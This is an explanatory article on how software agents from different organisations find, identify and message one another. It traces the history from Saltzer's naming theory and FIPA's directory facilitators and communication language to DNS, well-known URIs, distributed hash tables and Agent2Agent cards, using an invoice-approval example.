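# How AI Agents from Different Organisations Find, Identify and Message One Another: from FIPA Directories to Agent2Agent and Domain-Based Names

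## Names, addresses, directories and signatures: the background

A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation and exchanges messages with other such programs. Computer scientists were building agents long before the present wave of AI, but since 2025 a language model usually drives them. Two agents inside one company are easy to connect, because a single team can put each one's address in the other's settings. Agents from different companies have no shared team, so one agent has to find the other, learn what it does, check who is responsible for it and send messages in a form it accepts. A standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote specifications for this in the late 1990s. In April 2025 Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for the same purpose, which lets one agent delegate a task to another over the web.

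Acme, an invented company, owns the domain acme.example. Its finance department runs an agent that compares each incoming invoice with the purchase order and approves or rejects it. A supplier has delivered goods to Acme and wants its own agent to submit the invoice and collect the answer. Neither firm has connected the two agents.

The supplier's agent therefore has to start with discovery, which *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines as locating others that can perform a desired function and obtaining enough information to begin an interaction. The most important piece of that information is the endpoint, the network location, usually a URL, that accepts the agent's messages. Suppose discovery succeeds, but a year later Acme switches to a cheaper cloud provider and its agent starts running on different machines.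 This is a migration, a term that also covers a change of domain or owner, and it raises a problem that network engineers met decades ago.

### Names, addresses and routes

In 1978 John Shoch suggested that a name identifies what you want, an address identifies where it is, and a route identifies a way to get there. Saltzer (1993), in *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, a paper first published in 1982, kept these definitions but argued that three terms were too few. Saltzer distinguished four kinds of thing: a service, the computer ("node") that runs it, the point where that computer attaches to the network, and the path that leads there. A binding records a link between them, such as which node a service runs on or which attachment point a node uses. Any binding may need to change, so a service that moves can keep its identity only if its name stays the same when its binding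 changes.

In Acme's case the service is invoice approval, the node is a rented server, the attachment point is the server's numerical IP address, and the path is whichever route the routers choose at the time. Saltzer treats an address as the name of the thing one level below, so the server's name is the service's address, and the IP address is the server's address.

His example of how this goes wrong comes from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The label RADC-Multics named port 0 on one network switch, although it looked like the name of a computer at the Rome Air Development Center, or of the service that the centre ran on it. If the centre had plugged the machine in somewhere else, either all the users would have had to learn a new label or the operators of every other computer on the network would have had to edit their tables. Saltzer saw the need to change more than one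 table as the sign of the confusion. Mail had the same problem. Any of four computers at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman could accept mail for the other three, but when one was down, the sender had to realise that a different-looking name led to the same service.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, opens with the modern counterpart, an invoice-approval agent whose only identity is its URL. When the company changes cloud provider, the URL changes and every workflow that refers to it breaks. In Acme's case, the supplier's agent might have stored `https://acme-approver.cloud-one.example/`, a location under the old provider's domain. After the move, the next invoice is not delivered, or it goes to whichever customer has since taken over that hostname. An auditor who later finds the old and new URLs in the supplier's logs cannot tell from them whether one agent or two approved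 the invoices.

### The five parts of discovery

Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, divide the work of finding and messaging an agent into lookup, name, description, trust and interaction. Lookup finds a candidate agent and returns its name. The name leads to a description, which lists what the agent can do, where its endpoint is and how to log in. Trust covers how to decide whether to rely on the name and description, and interaction is the exchange of messages.

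Lookup is easy when the supplier already has Acme's domain, acme.example, perhaps from the purchase order. The supplier's agent fetches a description from a fixed place on Acme's website, which gives the endpoint where the invoice agent accepts A2A messages and the kind of login it requires. The supplier's agent checks that the website belongs to the holder of acme.example, logs in and sends the invoice. If the supplier wanted any firm that insures freight to Norway, it would have no name to start from, and lookup would be the hardest part of the job.

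Very little of the machinery behind these steps is specific to agents. Most of it has run the web for years.

### What a domain name provides

The Domain Name System (DNS) is a table, spread over many servers, that maps domain names to records. A record usually holds a machine's IP address, but it can also hold plain text or the location of a service. Authority over a name is delegated from right to left. To find agents.acme.example, a computer queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .example, which in turn refer it to the servers that Acme has chosen. Whoever holds the registration for acme.example decides what every record beneath it contains. Domain control is this power to publish DNS records, or files on a website, under a domain name.

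Outsiders can test whether someone controls a domain. In the usual method, described in *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, 2026), a service asks the applicant to publish a DNS record with specific content, then checks whether the record has appeared. Someone who did not control acme.example could not publish the record under that name. Similar checks use email or a file on the website.

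Software mostly handles domain names as parts of longer strings. A Uniform Resource Identifier (URI) is a string in a standard syntax that identifies something, such as a web page, a person or a printed book. A Uniform Resource Locator (URL) is a URI that also provides a way to reach the thing. In `https://agents.acme.example/approver`, for instance, `https` is the protocol, `agents.acme.example` is the host and `/approver` is the path on that host. A Uniform Resource Name (URN) is meant to remain unique and valid even after the thing it identifies is gone, just as an ISBN still identifies a book that is out of print.

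These categories are less firm than they look. Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter (2005) observe in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the standard that defines URI syntax, that whether a URI works as a name often depends more on the persistence and care of whoever assigns it than on the type of URI. In Rodriguez's example, the agent is under the company's own domain, so the company could have kept the URL and changed one DNS record to point to the new provider's machines. The break is hard to avoid only when the hostname belongs to the provider, as in the cloud-one.example case, or when the company gives up the domain.

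A domain name still does not tell a visitor where on the site to look. *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (Nottingham, 2019) sets aside the path `/.well-known/` for this purpose. Projects register the filenames they use there, along with a specification of each file's format, so that no two claim the same name. A2A uses the filename `agent-card.json` for its agent card, a structured text file in which an agent's operator states the agent's name, skills, endpoints and login methods. The supplier's agent would request `https://acme.example/.well-known/agent-card.json` and either get the card or learn that there is none.

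Nottingham leaves each application to decide which host to query and how far the file's contents apply. A file on acme.example might also set rules for agents.acme.example, but different people may run the two hosts, and software that assumes a link between them can hand control to an attacker. Nottingham also points out that some operating systems hide folders whose names begin with a dot, such as .well-known. An intruder who gains write access to that folder controls what Acme appears to publish, and the administrator may not notice.

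### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys. Acme keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Acme's software uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly compute a new signature that passes without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not who the holder is.

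Certificates partly fill that gap. A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to whoever controls a given domain. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how one large authority issues them for free. Software on the web server generates a key pair and proves to the authority that its operator controls the domain. It can then request certificates for that domain. When the supplier's agent opens a secure (HTTPS) connection to acme.example, the server presents its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The supplier's agent can then be confident that it has reached a genuine server for acme.example and that nobody has changed the card in transit. Jimenez and colleagues note that this does not establish trust in the agent behind the domain.

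The protection also ends with the connection. If the supplier's agent gets Acme's card from a third party's directory, the certificate identifies only the directory, so the agent has to trust the directory that the card is Acme's. Acme can solve this by signing the card itself, because the signature stays with the file when it is copied. Another party, called the issuer, can also sign a statement about an agent, for example that it may approve invoices up to a certain sum. This signed statement is called an attestation.

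### Directories, and lookup without an owner

When the supplier has no domain to start from, it needs a directory, also called a registry, which is a service that stores descriptions of agents and answers queries about them. The operator of a directory decides who appears in it, and an outage there stops every lookup. Federation reduces this dependence by having separate directories answer or forward one another's queries. A distributed hash table (DHT) has no central operator and spreads the table over all participating computers. *Chord* (Stoica, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compares this with DNS, which also maps keys to values but relies on special root servers. A DHT could provide the same service without them.

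*Kademlia*, by Maymounkov and Mazières, describes the design that Rodriguez adopts for finding one record among a million computers when no computer has the full list. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a random-looking number, converts the record's label into a 160-bit key. The same label always gives the same key. Each participating computer, or node, picks a random 160-bit number as its ID, and the nodes whose IDs are closest to the key store the record.

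"Closest" here means having the smallest distance, where the distance between two numbers is the binary number with a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The distance between 1011 and 1001 is 0010, or 2, while the distance between 1011 and 0011 is 1000, or 8. Numbers that share their leading digits are therefore near each other.

Every node keeps a few contacts at each scale of distance: some in the far half of the number space, some in the next quarter, and so on. To find a key, the supplier's agent queries the contacts it has nearest to that key. They return contacts that are nearer still, and the agent queries those in turn. Each round cuts the remaining distance at least in half, matching one more leading binary digit of the key. With N nodes scattered at random, the node closest to the key shares roughly log₂ N leading digits with it, so a lookup takes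 about log₂ N steps plus a small constant. For a million nodes that is about 20 steps, and doubling the network adds only one.

This arrangement suits an agent that moves, because Acme can publish a new record with the new endpoint under the same key, and people can still use that key to find it. Kademlia also makes publishers renew their records every 24 hours, so outdated copies may remain for a while but eventually expire.

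A DHT does not verify that a record is genuine. Stoica and colleagues leave authentication to the application built on top, so unless that application requires a signature, an impostor can store a record under Acme's key as easily as Acme can. A DHT also cannot search in the ordinary sense, because it only looks up exact keys. A query for "invoice approval" finds Acme's agent only if someone has already stored the agent's record under a key made from those words.

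### Two tests for any scheme

The first test is what a stranger can verify. Control of a domain is the easiest thing to check, for the reasons above. But a fraudster can register acme-invoices.example and get a valid certificate for it, so the supplier still needs outside evidence, such as the address on a signed contract, that acme.example belongs to the Acme it does business with. The supplier can also check that a file came from Acme if the file is signed and the supplier has good reason to believe the public key is Acme's.

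Whether a claim is true is harder to establish. Suppose the card states that the agent may approve invoices up to €10,000. A signature proves that Acme made the statement, and since Acme decides what its own agent may approve, that is probably enough. If the card also states that the agent never stores data outside the EU, Acme's signature does little to show that this is true. An auditor's attestation would help, if the supplier has reason to trust the auditor. No record that the supplier can fetch in advance will prove that the agent will behave well, for example by keeping the supplier's prices confidential. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has a working group on agent discovery. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes both identity management and the evaluation of trust.

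The second test is whether, after the agent moves, the old name still leads to it, signed statements about it still hold, and references in contracts and logs still point to the right thing. A change of machine is harmless if Acme's name for the agent does not depend on the machine. A change of domain can cause problems, as Saltzer foresaw. A table of bindings lets a service move, but does not let it take a new name, because the old name also sits in users' programs and documentation, and in "scribbled notes and advertising copy".

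A change of owner can cause the opposite problem. If Acme sells its invoicing business, or lets acme.example lapse and someone else registers it, the old name may keep working. The supplier's agent would then find a valid certificate and a live endpoint, and send its invoices to a different company.

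## 1996–2002: FIPA's agent names and directory facilitators

FIPA began with telecommunications and electronics companies. In April 1996, people from 26 companies and organisations in eight countries met in London and agreed to found it (Chiariglione, 1996, *Resolutions of the London meeting*). Chiariglione's *London meeting attendance list* includes IBM, Philips, Siemens, Nokia, Alcatel and France Télécom. The founders' idea of an agent covered any mass-market device that could pursue a person's goals with a high degree of intelligence, which is presumably why the name has "physical" in it.

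The new body was based in Geneva, and its statutes opened membership to any company, partnership, government body or international organisation that supported its purpose (FIPA, 1996). In its later mission statement, FIPA dropped the mention of devices and aimed to have agents work together across different vendors' platforms in commercial and industrial settings. At the time, an agent built with one vendor's tools could rarely exchange messages with an agent built with another's.

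FIPA approved its first specifications in Munich in October 1997. *FIPA 97 specification* (Chiariglione, 1997) lists agent management as part 1, ahead of the language for messages. By October 2001, FIPA had reworked that part into the *Agent Management Specification* (FIPA, 2001), which contains the rules for naming, registering and finding agents. According to UMBC (2005), a university archive of news about agents, FIPA had 56 members from 17 countries in January 2000, and its principal members voted in December 2002 to promote 23 experimental specifications to standard status.

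### The platform and its three services

A FIPA agent runs on an agent platform, which consists of the machines, the operating system, the support software and the agents. A platform can be one program on one computer or a system spread over many. FIPA left the platform's internal design to its vendor and standardised only how its agents interact with agents outside it.

Exactly one agent management system runs each platform. It creates and removes agents, controls whether an agent from elsewhere may join, and can force an agent to stop. It also keeps the platform's white pages, an index of every resident agent by name. An agent must register with it to get a valid identifier and to send or receive messages through the platform.

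The directory facilitator keeps the yellow pages, where agents advertise their services and look for those of others. FIPA's 2001 text required at least one on every platform, although the Hansung University tutorial *FIPA Compliant Agents* describes it as optional. The message transport service carries messages between agents on the same platform or on different ones.

Suppose Acme runs a platform at acme.example. Its management system has the reserved name `ams@acme.example`, and its default directory facilitator has `df@acme.example`. A supplier that knows Acme's domain therefore knows the name of Acme's directory, much as a web client today knows the well-known path. The supplier still needs the platform's network address, and FIPA did not define a way to derive it from the name.

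### The FIPA agent identifier

FIPA's record of who an agent is has three standard fields, and developers can add others, such as nicknames or roles. For Acme's agent it might look like this:

```
(agent-identifier
  :name approver@acme.example
  :addresses (sequence iiop://acme.example/acc)
  :resolvers (sequence
    (agent-identifier
      :name ams@tradehub.example
      :addresses (sequence iiop://tradehub.example/acc))))
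```

The name is the only mandatory field. FIPA wanted it to be globally unique and suggested simply joining the agent's own name and the address of its home platform with an @ sign. The home platform is the one where the agent was created, even if the agent now runs elsewhere.

The addresses, written as URLs and listed in order of preference, are places where the agent can receive messages. `iiop` is a protocol of the period for calls between programs on different machines. The resolvers are other agents, usually management systems, that can supply the agent's current addresses. Here Acme's agent has also registered with the management system of tradehub.example, an invented platform run by an industry association. FIPA allowed this double registration if the second platform supported it, and that platform then forwarded messages to the address the agent had given.

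A supplier's agent that has the name but no working address sends a search for `approver@acme.example` to the first resolver in the list, `ams@tradehub.example`. If Acme's agent has registered there, the reply contains its record. The supplier's agent copies the addresses from that record into its own copy of the identifier and sends its message. If the search fails, it can try the next resolver.

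### What an agent registers

The resolver helps only someone who already has a name. For everyone else Acme's agent has to advertise, which it does by registering a description with a directory facilitator:

```
(df-agent-description
  :name (agent-identifier
    :name approver@acme.example
    :addresses (sequence iiop://acme.example/acc))
  :protocol (set FIPA-Request)
  :ontology (set invoicing)
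  :language (set FIPA-SL0)
  :services (set
    (service-description
      :name approval-1
      :type invoice-approval
      :ownership Acme
      :properties (set
        (property :name limit-eur :value 10000)))))
```

The outer record gives the agent's identifier, the patterns of exchange it can follow, the vocabularies it supports (FIPA called these ontologies) and the languages in which it can read message content. Each inner record describes one service, and an agent can list several. A service has a name, a type, an owner and any properties its developer chooses to add.

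In August 2000, FIPA made every field in both records optional so that software could use the same structure, partly filled in, as a search query. A registration must still include a valid identifier.

The 2001 record has no expiry date, so a crashed agent's entry stays until someone removes it. Later FIPA material includes a lease time, after which a registration lapses unless the agent renews it. The lease time appears in the sample directory record in Greenwood's tutorial *FIPA* (2004) and in the records of Jadex, a toolkit for building agents. Kademlia's 24-hour renewal serves roughly the same purpose in a distributed hash table.

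### Registering, changing and searching

A directory facilitator supports four operations. Registering adds a description, and deregistering removes it. Modifying replaces the whole stored description with a new one, so to change only the address, Acme's agent has to resend everything else. Searching returns the descriptions that match a query, or an empty set.

All four operations follow the same steps. Acme's agent sends `df@acme.example` a request that contains the operation and the record. The directory facilitator agrees, refuses, or replies that it does not understand the message. It refuses when it does not support the operation, when the sender is not authorised to request it, or when a field is missing. If it agrees, it carries out the operation and reports success or failure. It may fail, for instance, because the agent is already registered.

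The supplier's agent searches with a partial record:

```
(df-agent-description
  :services (set
    (service-description :type invoice-approval)))
```

A stored description matches if it has every field in the query with a matching value; other fields are ignored. This query would find Acme's agent and every other agent that has registered the type `invoice-approval`. The supplier could add `:ownership Acme` to narrow the results.

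A single value matches only if it is equal, so a supplier that searches for `approve-invoice` finds nothing. It also can't search for an agent that approves at least €6,000, because only a search for exactly 10000 would match `limit-eur`. FIPA addressed the differences in wording with the ontology field, since agents that use the same published vocabulary should also use the same words. Somebody still had to write a vocabulary for invoices and persuade both firms to adopt it.

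Where a field holds a set of values, FIPA seems to have intended that the stored set must contain everything in the query's set. But the written rule mistakenly puts the query's set on both sides of the comparison, and FIPA's own example contradicts the apparent intent. The query specifies two versions of FIPA's content language and the stored agent lists only one, yet FIPA treats them as a match. Two programmers who followed the document could have built directories that gave different answers to the same query.

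### How a search passes between directories

So far the supplier has searched Acme's directory, which it could do only because it already knew about Acme. To find a partner it has never heard of, it needs its own directory facilitator to forward the query to other facilitators.

FIPA did this with few additions. A directory facilitator is an agent, so it can register with another directory facilitator and list its service type as `fipa-df`. Suppose Acme's directory facilitator has registered with the one at tradehub.example, and tradehub's has registered with the supplier's. When the supplier's agent searches its local directory facilitator, that facilitator checks its own records and then extends the search to tradehub's. Tradehub's checks its own records and extends the search to Acme's, which holds the matching entry. The entry stays at Acme, so Acme has no copies to update elsewhere.

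The search is depth-first by default, which means it follows one directory and everything behind it as far as it can before turning to the next. The number of directories it reaches can grow quickly. If each directory facilitator lists five others, a search can reach 5 of them at one step, 25 at two and 125 at three, or 155 in total.

The supplier's agent can attach two limits to its search. `max-depth` sets how many steps the search may travel from the directory where it began, and `max-results` sets how many descriptions may come back. In the example, a maximum depth of 2 lets the search reach Acme, but with a maximum depth of 1 it stops at tradehub and the supplier's agent receives an empty set, just as it would if no such agent existed. If the supplier wants at most ten answers and the first branch yields ten, the search ends before it reaches any other branch, so those ten may not be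 the best.

Both limits are optional, and directories may register with each other, so the supplier's directory could pass a query to tradehub's, which could pass it straight back. The only safeguard in the 2001 text is the depth limit, which stops this after a few rounds. The search constraints in Jadex also include a search identifier, which lets a directory recognise a query it has already handled. In the 2001 text's sample search, the request mistakenly contains a `min-depth`, which FIPA never defined, and the reply repeats it as `max-depth`.

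Some software did not forward searches at all. FIPA-OS, another toolkit for FIPA agents, lacked forwarding features in version 1.3.3, according to a code comment by a programmer who worked with it. The workaround was a separate lookup agent with a fixed list of directory facilitators, which somebody had to update by hand.

### Does a FIPA agent change identity when it changes address?

In the 2026 paper, Rodriguez treats a FIPA agent's entire identifier, including its addresses, as its identity, so "When addresses change, the identity changes." On this reading, Acme would have to register its agent again after every move, and the auditor would face the same puzzle as with the changed URL. Rodriguez therefore marks FIPA, in a comparison of naming schemes, as failing the requirement that identity should not depend on location.

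The *Agent Management Specification*, by contrast, states in a footnote that an agent's name cannot change during the agent's lifetime, but the other fields can. The main text gives updating the transport addresses as an ordinary example of such a change, and describes the name alone as the unique way to refer to the agent.

FIPA also wrote that the mandatory parameters of an agent identifier (AID) "can only be changed by the agent to whom the AID belongs". Since the name is the only mandatory parameter, this seems to let an agent change its own name, which the footnote forbids. ADF's *Class AID*, the documentation of a Java library for FIPA agents, repeats the sentence with "name parameter" in place of "mandatory parameters". Whether or not an agent may change its name, getting a new address does not affect the name.

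The 2001 text gives no explicit rule for when two identifiers denote the same agent, so programmers had to choose one. In ADF, two identifiers are equivalent if their names match, ignoring case. JADE, an open-source toolkit for FIPA agents, uses the same rule. A JADE programmer can delete every address from an identifier, and it will still equal the original.

So Rodriguez's claim is wrong as stated. If Acme moves its platform to new machines and keeps acme.example, the agent is still `approver@acme.example`. The supplier's logs show the same name before and after the move, and Acme only has to update the addresses in its registrations.

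The claim is stronger for some other moves, because FIPA names usually contain a location. The sample message in Greenwood's tutorial is from `dominic-agent@whitestein.com:8080` to `rex-hotel@tcp://hotelrex.com:6600`. Both names include a port number, and the second also includes a transport protocol. If the hotel's platform moved to another port, the agent would keep its name, which would then contain the wrong port. The label RADC-Multics in Saltzer's example had the same fault.

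Suppose Acme had created its agent on a cloud provider's platform, as `approver@cloud-one.example`. If Acme then moves to a new provider, the agent must keep the old provider's domain in its name for as long as it exists. A supplier that looks for it through `ams@cloud-one.example` depends on a company with no reason left to help. The resolvers were FIPA's remedy, but they work only if Acme listed one outside the old provider's control, such as tradehub's, and the supplier had already stored it.

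In FIPA's design, the message transport service holds messages for an agent in transit, or forwards them to its new location if the agent has left a forwarding instruction. A separate document, the *Agent Management Support for Mobility Specification* (FIPA, 2001), covers agents that move between platforms, but it was still preliminary in August 2001.

FIPA also allowed a platform to give an agent's name to another agent that requested it, once the first had deregistered from the platform's management system. A year after Acme leaves, `approver@cloud-one.example` could belong to another customer's agent. The logs the auditor reads would then contain the same name for two different agents, which is a better reason to doubt a FIPA audit trail than the one Rodriguez gives.

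FIPA set a stricter standard for identifying its own publications than for naming agents. It registered a URN namespace for its specifications and other documents because, as Bellifemine explained in the registration, it wanted globally unique, persistent and location-independent identifiers. Agent names were unique only if platforms chose them carefully, and they lasted only as long as the agent did.

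### What the directory checked

FIPA called the directory facilitator the "trusted, benign custodian" of the agent directory. "Trusted" meant that the facilitator had to try to keep its list of agents accurate, complete and timely, and "benign" meant that it had to serve all authorised agents without discrimination. These duties applied to whoever ran the directory and did not guarantee that the listed agents were trustworthy.

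When an agent joins a platform, the management system checks its description, and in particular whether another agent on the platform already has its name. The directory facilitator checks whether an agent has permission to change an entry. In one of FIPA's sample dialogues, an agent called dummy tries to change scheduler-agent's description, and the directory refuses because dummy lacks the authority. A directory may also restrict who can read its entries.

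Users of the directory had to take almost everything else on trust. FIPA did not restrict what information an agent could register and warned that a directory could not guarantee its accuracy. For example, `:ownership Acme` was a string that the registrant supplied. Registration did not commit an agent to anything, so Acme's agent could advertise invoice approval and refuse every invoice.

The name is also open to abuse, because nothing in the rules connects `approver@acme.example` with control of the domain acme.example. Suppose Acme has never registered with tradehub. A fraudster could register there as `approver@acme.example` and give an address on its own server. Tradehub's management system would accept the name because no other agent there had it. A supplier that searched tradehub's directory would find a plausible record and send its invoices to the fraudster. If Acme's real agent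 later tried to register, it would get an error because the name was taken. FIPA allowed platforms to set conditions for registration, such as checking with acme.example first, but did not require them to.

FIPA (1998) published an *Agent Security Management Specification* as part 10 of that year's set, but had marked it obsolete by August 2000 without listing a replacement. The envelope around a FIPA message, which carries the delivery details, has an optional field for encryption and certification data. This field could help the supplier check a message from Acme, if both sides used it and agreed on whose certificates to accept. The directory record in the 2001 text has no such field, so the supplier could not check an entry that it found through somebody else's directory. In 2004, Greenwood still listed security among FIPA's ongoing work.

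## 1998–2006: FIPA's message language, the networks that joined FIPA platforms, and their decline

Once the supplier's agent gets Acme's record from a directory, it has to send a message that Acme's agent can read and act on. FIPA wanted this to work between programs whose developers had never met, so it standardised the language of the messages as well.

The first such language that many separate projects shared was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). It came out of a research programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded around 1990. A KQML message gives its type, its sender, its receiver and its content:

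```
(tell :sender A :receiver B :content "raining")
```

The types come from the philosophy of language, where John Searle and others used the term speech acts for things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering or asking. Agent researchers call the label for the act, here `tell`, the performative. KQML also had performatives for finding other agents, a job that FIPA gave to the directory facilitator.

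Different projects interpreted KQML's loose definitions differently, so several dialects arose and agents from different projects often could not understand each other. FIPA hoped to prevent this with a language whose meaning was defined exactly in mathematical logic. France Télécom already had such a language, ARCOL, and offered it for standardisation together with three protocols in its *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. FIPA based its Agent Communication Language (ACL) on ARCOL.

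### A message and its fields

In FIPA's language, a request to approve an invoice for €6,000 might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name billing@supplier.example)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name approver@acme.example))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name approver@acme.example)
        (approve-invoice inv-2041 6000 EUR)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology invoicing
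  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id billing@supplier.example-17
  :reply-with msg-1
  :reply-by 20021210T170000000Z)
```

The content is an expression in FIPA-SL, a logical notation, and uses terms from the vocabulary named in the ontology field. The conversation identifier must be globally unique, so FIPA suggested joining the sender's name to a running number, as in this example. Because the identifier contains no network address, it still links the messages if one of the agents moves to a new address during the conversation.

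The *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists 13 fields, and this message uses ten. Of the other three, `reply-to` directs answers to a different agent, `encoding` states how the content is encoded, and `in-reply-to` would contain `msg-1` in the answer from Acme's agent. Only the performative is mandatory, and a sender may leave out its own name to stay anonymous. None of the fields holds a signature, so without the envelope's optional security data anybody could write `approver@acme.example` in the sender field.

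FIPA's companion *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defined 22 performatives. A compliant agent had to support only `not-understood`, so two agents could both follow the standard and have no useful message in common.

The `protocol` field specifies which sequence of messages Acme's agent should expect. Here it is the request protocol, which has the same steps as a request to a directory facilitator. FIPA (2002) allowed Acme's agent to skip the agreement if it could do the work quickly. At any point, either side can reply that it did not understand, which may end the exchange and cancel any commitments made in it.

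### Bidding with the contract net

Suppose the supplier also wants to insure a shipment to Norway and has found five insurers' agents in a directory. FIPA's contract net protocol, an adaptation of a design by Smith and Davis, lets it collect competing offers. The supplier's agent starts by sending each insurer a call for proposals:

```
(cfp
  :sender (agent-identifier :name shipping@supplier.example)
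  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name quotes@nordsure.example))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name quotes@nordsure.example)
        (insure shipment-88))
      (any ?x (and (= (premium shipment-88) ?x) (< ?x 200))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology freight-insurance
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id shipping@supplier.example-88
  :reply-by 20021205T120000000Z)
```

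In the last part of the content, the supplier's agent asks what premium, below €200, the insurer would charge for the job. Say one insurer refuses, one never answers, and three send a `propose` message with premiums of €150, €180 and €190. At the deadline the supplier's agent compares the offers and sends `accept-proposal` to the cheapest and `reject-proposal` to the other two. If the silent insurer makes an offer five minutes later, it is rejected as late under the protocol. The winner arranges the cover and reports the result or a failure. The initiator need not choose the lowest price, and may accept several offers or none. In an iterated version of the protocol, it can also revise the call and ask for better offers.

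FIPA made proposals binding, so an insurer whose offer the supplier accepts "acquires a commitment to perform the task", but the protocol cannot enforce this. The formal definition of `propose` is also weaker than "binding" suggests, because the bidder only declares that it will intend to do the job once the other side wants it done and the conditions hold.

FIPA limited the formal definition of `cfp` to one unknown value, here the premium. An insurer quoting both a premium and an excess would need more than this definition. FIPA's own example also contains a mistake. Agent j asks agent i to sell 50 boxes of plums, but then j, the buyer, offers to sell them to i.

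Developers seldom had to write such messages by hand. The most common toolkit was JADE, which Telecom Italia's research laboratory began in the late 1990s and released as open source in 2000. In JADE, a message is a Java object with FIPA's fields, and the software converts it to bytes for sending. For bidding, JADE's *ContractNetInitiator* handles the order of the messages, and the programmer adds code for business decisions, such as how to choose among the offers. If Acme and its supplier both used JADE and agreed on the vocabulary, they could have had a working exchange fairly quickly. Because both sides ran the same software, the exchange would have been a weak test of whether FIPA's documents were enough for two independently written programs to communicate.

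### What "inform" means

FIPA defined each performative by what must hold before an agent sends it and what the agent hopes to achieve. When Acme's agent tells the supplier's agent that it has approved the invoice, it uses `inform`, which FIPA defined as follows:

```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
   FP:  Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
   RE:  Bⱼφ
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| i, j | sender and receiver | Acme's agent, the supplier's agent |
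| φ | a proposition | "Acme has approved invoice 2041" |
| FP | feasibility preconditions, which must hold before i sends the message | |
| RE | rational effect, the result for which i sends it | |
| Bᵢφ | i believes φ | Acme's agent believes that Acme has approved it |
| Bifⱼφ | j believes φ or believes that φ is false | the supplier's agent has made up its mind |
| Uifⱼφ | j is unsure, but thinks either φ or its opposite more likely | the supplier's agent has a hunch |
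| ¬, ∧, ∨ | not, and, or | |

Acme's agent may therefore send the message only if it believes that Acme has approved the invoice and does not believe that the supplier's agent already has a view on this. If it thinks the supplier's agent considers approval likely but is unsure, it should use `confirm`. If it thinks the supplier's agent considers approval unlikely or believes Acme has not approved the invoice, it should use `disconfirm`. These rules keep the three performatives distinct, but two agents that have just settled on a price of €6,000 cannot close the deal by repeating "so the price is €6,000" with `inform`, because each believes that the other already knows the price.

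The rational effect is an aim, and sending the message does not guarantee it. The supplier's agent may not trust Acme's agent enough to believe that Acme has approved the invoice. It may conclude only that Acme's agent believes this and wants the supplier's agent to believe it too. Even that conclusion assumes the sender is sincere. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put those cases outside the specification's scope.

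### The dispute over verifiable meaning

Acme's agent breaks the standard if it sends an `inform` message it doesn't believe, but an outsider would have trouble finding out. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) explains why, restating an objection from the previous year. FIPA's rule amounts to a specification for the sending program, so checking compliance should be an ordinary problem of proving that a program meets its specification. But that proof requires knowing what the program believes, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program.

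FIPA had made this harder by leaving the design of agents open. An agent's goals and intentions could be explicit items in memory, or implicit in the assumptions behind "a simple Java or database agent". If Acme's agent reports an approval while Acme's database lists the invoice as rejected, the agent may have lied or read an old copy, or its programmer may have used the wrong message type. The supplier cannot tell which from FIPA's definition. FIPA wrote that it had not solved conformance testing and left it for later work.

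Wooldridge replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that depends only on the program's state. An agent knows φ if φ is true whenever during the run the agent is at the same line of its program with the same values in memory. An agent that sends `inform` must know the message's content in this sense.

In Wooldridge's example, a short program sets a variable x to 5 and promises not to announce "x is greater than 6" until x is 7. It then adds 1 to x until x is greater than 6, and makes the announcement. Whenever it reaches the announcement, x is 7 and is stored in the agent's own memory, so the agent knows that x is greater than 6. The promise also holds, because x has already reached 7. Wooldridge outlined how to turn this reasoning into a formal proof and offered the language, which has four performatives, as a proof of concept.

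Other researchers also tied meaning to code. In *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification*, Huget and Wooldridge (2004) applied model checking, which automatically tests whether every possible run of a finite system meets a specification, to agents written in a programming language with explicit beliefs and intentions. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) defined the effects of messages within an agent programming language, where a belief can be a definite part of the program's state. These methods help a developer who has the source code. Acme would be unlikely to give its supplier the code of its finance system, and even if it did, the supplier could not be sure that Acme's servers were running the same code.

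In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected altogether to defining messages by mental states, because agents from different firms work in different ways and nobody can determine their beliefs and intentions uniformly. Singh proposed to define a message by the public commitments it creates. When Acme's agent reports that it has approved an invoice for payment within 30 days, Acme becomes committed to pay. If the money has not come by day 31, the supplier can show the message and its bank statement to a third party, and it makes no difference what the agent believed.

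This comes much closer to something a stranger can check, but it needs an agreed rule for what each message commits its sender to, and proof of who sent the message. It also helps little with statements of fact, such as a claim that Acme stores all invoices in the EU, unless someone can check the fact itself. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti worked out some of the rules by modelling an "artificial institution" with norms and authorisations. They defined messages by their effects on commitments but kept a syntax compatible with FIPA's, so developers could in principle have changed what messages meant without changing their syntax.

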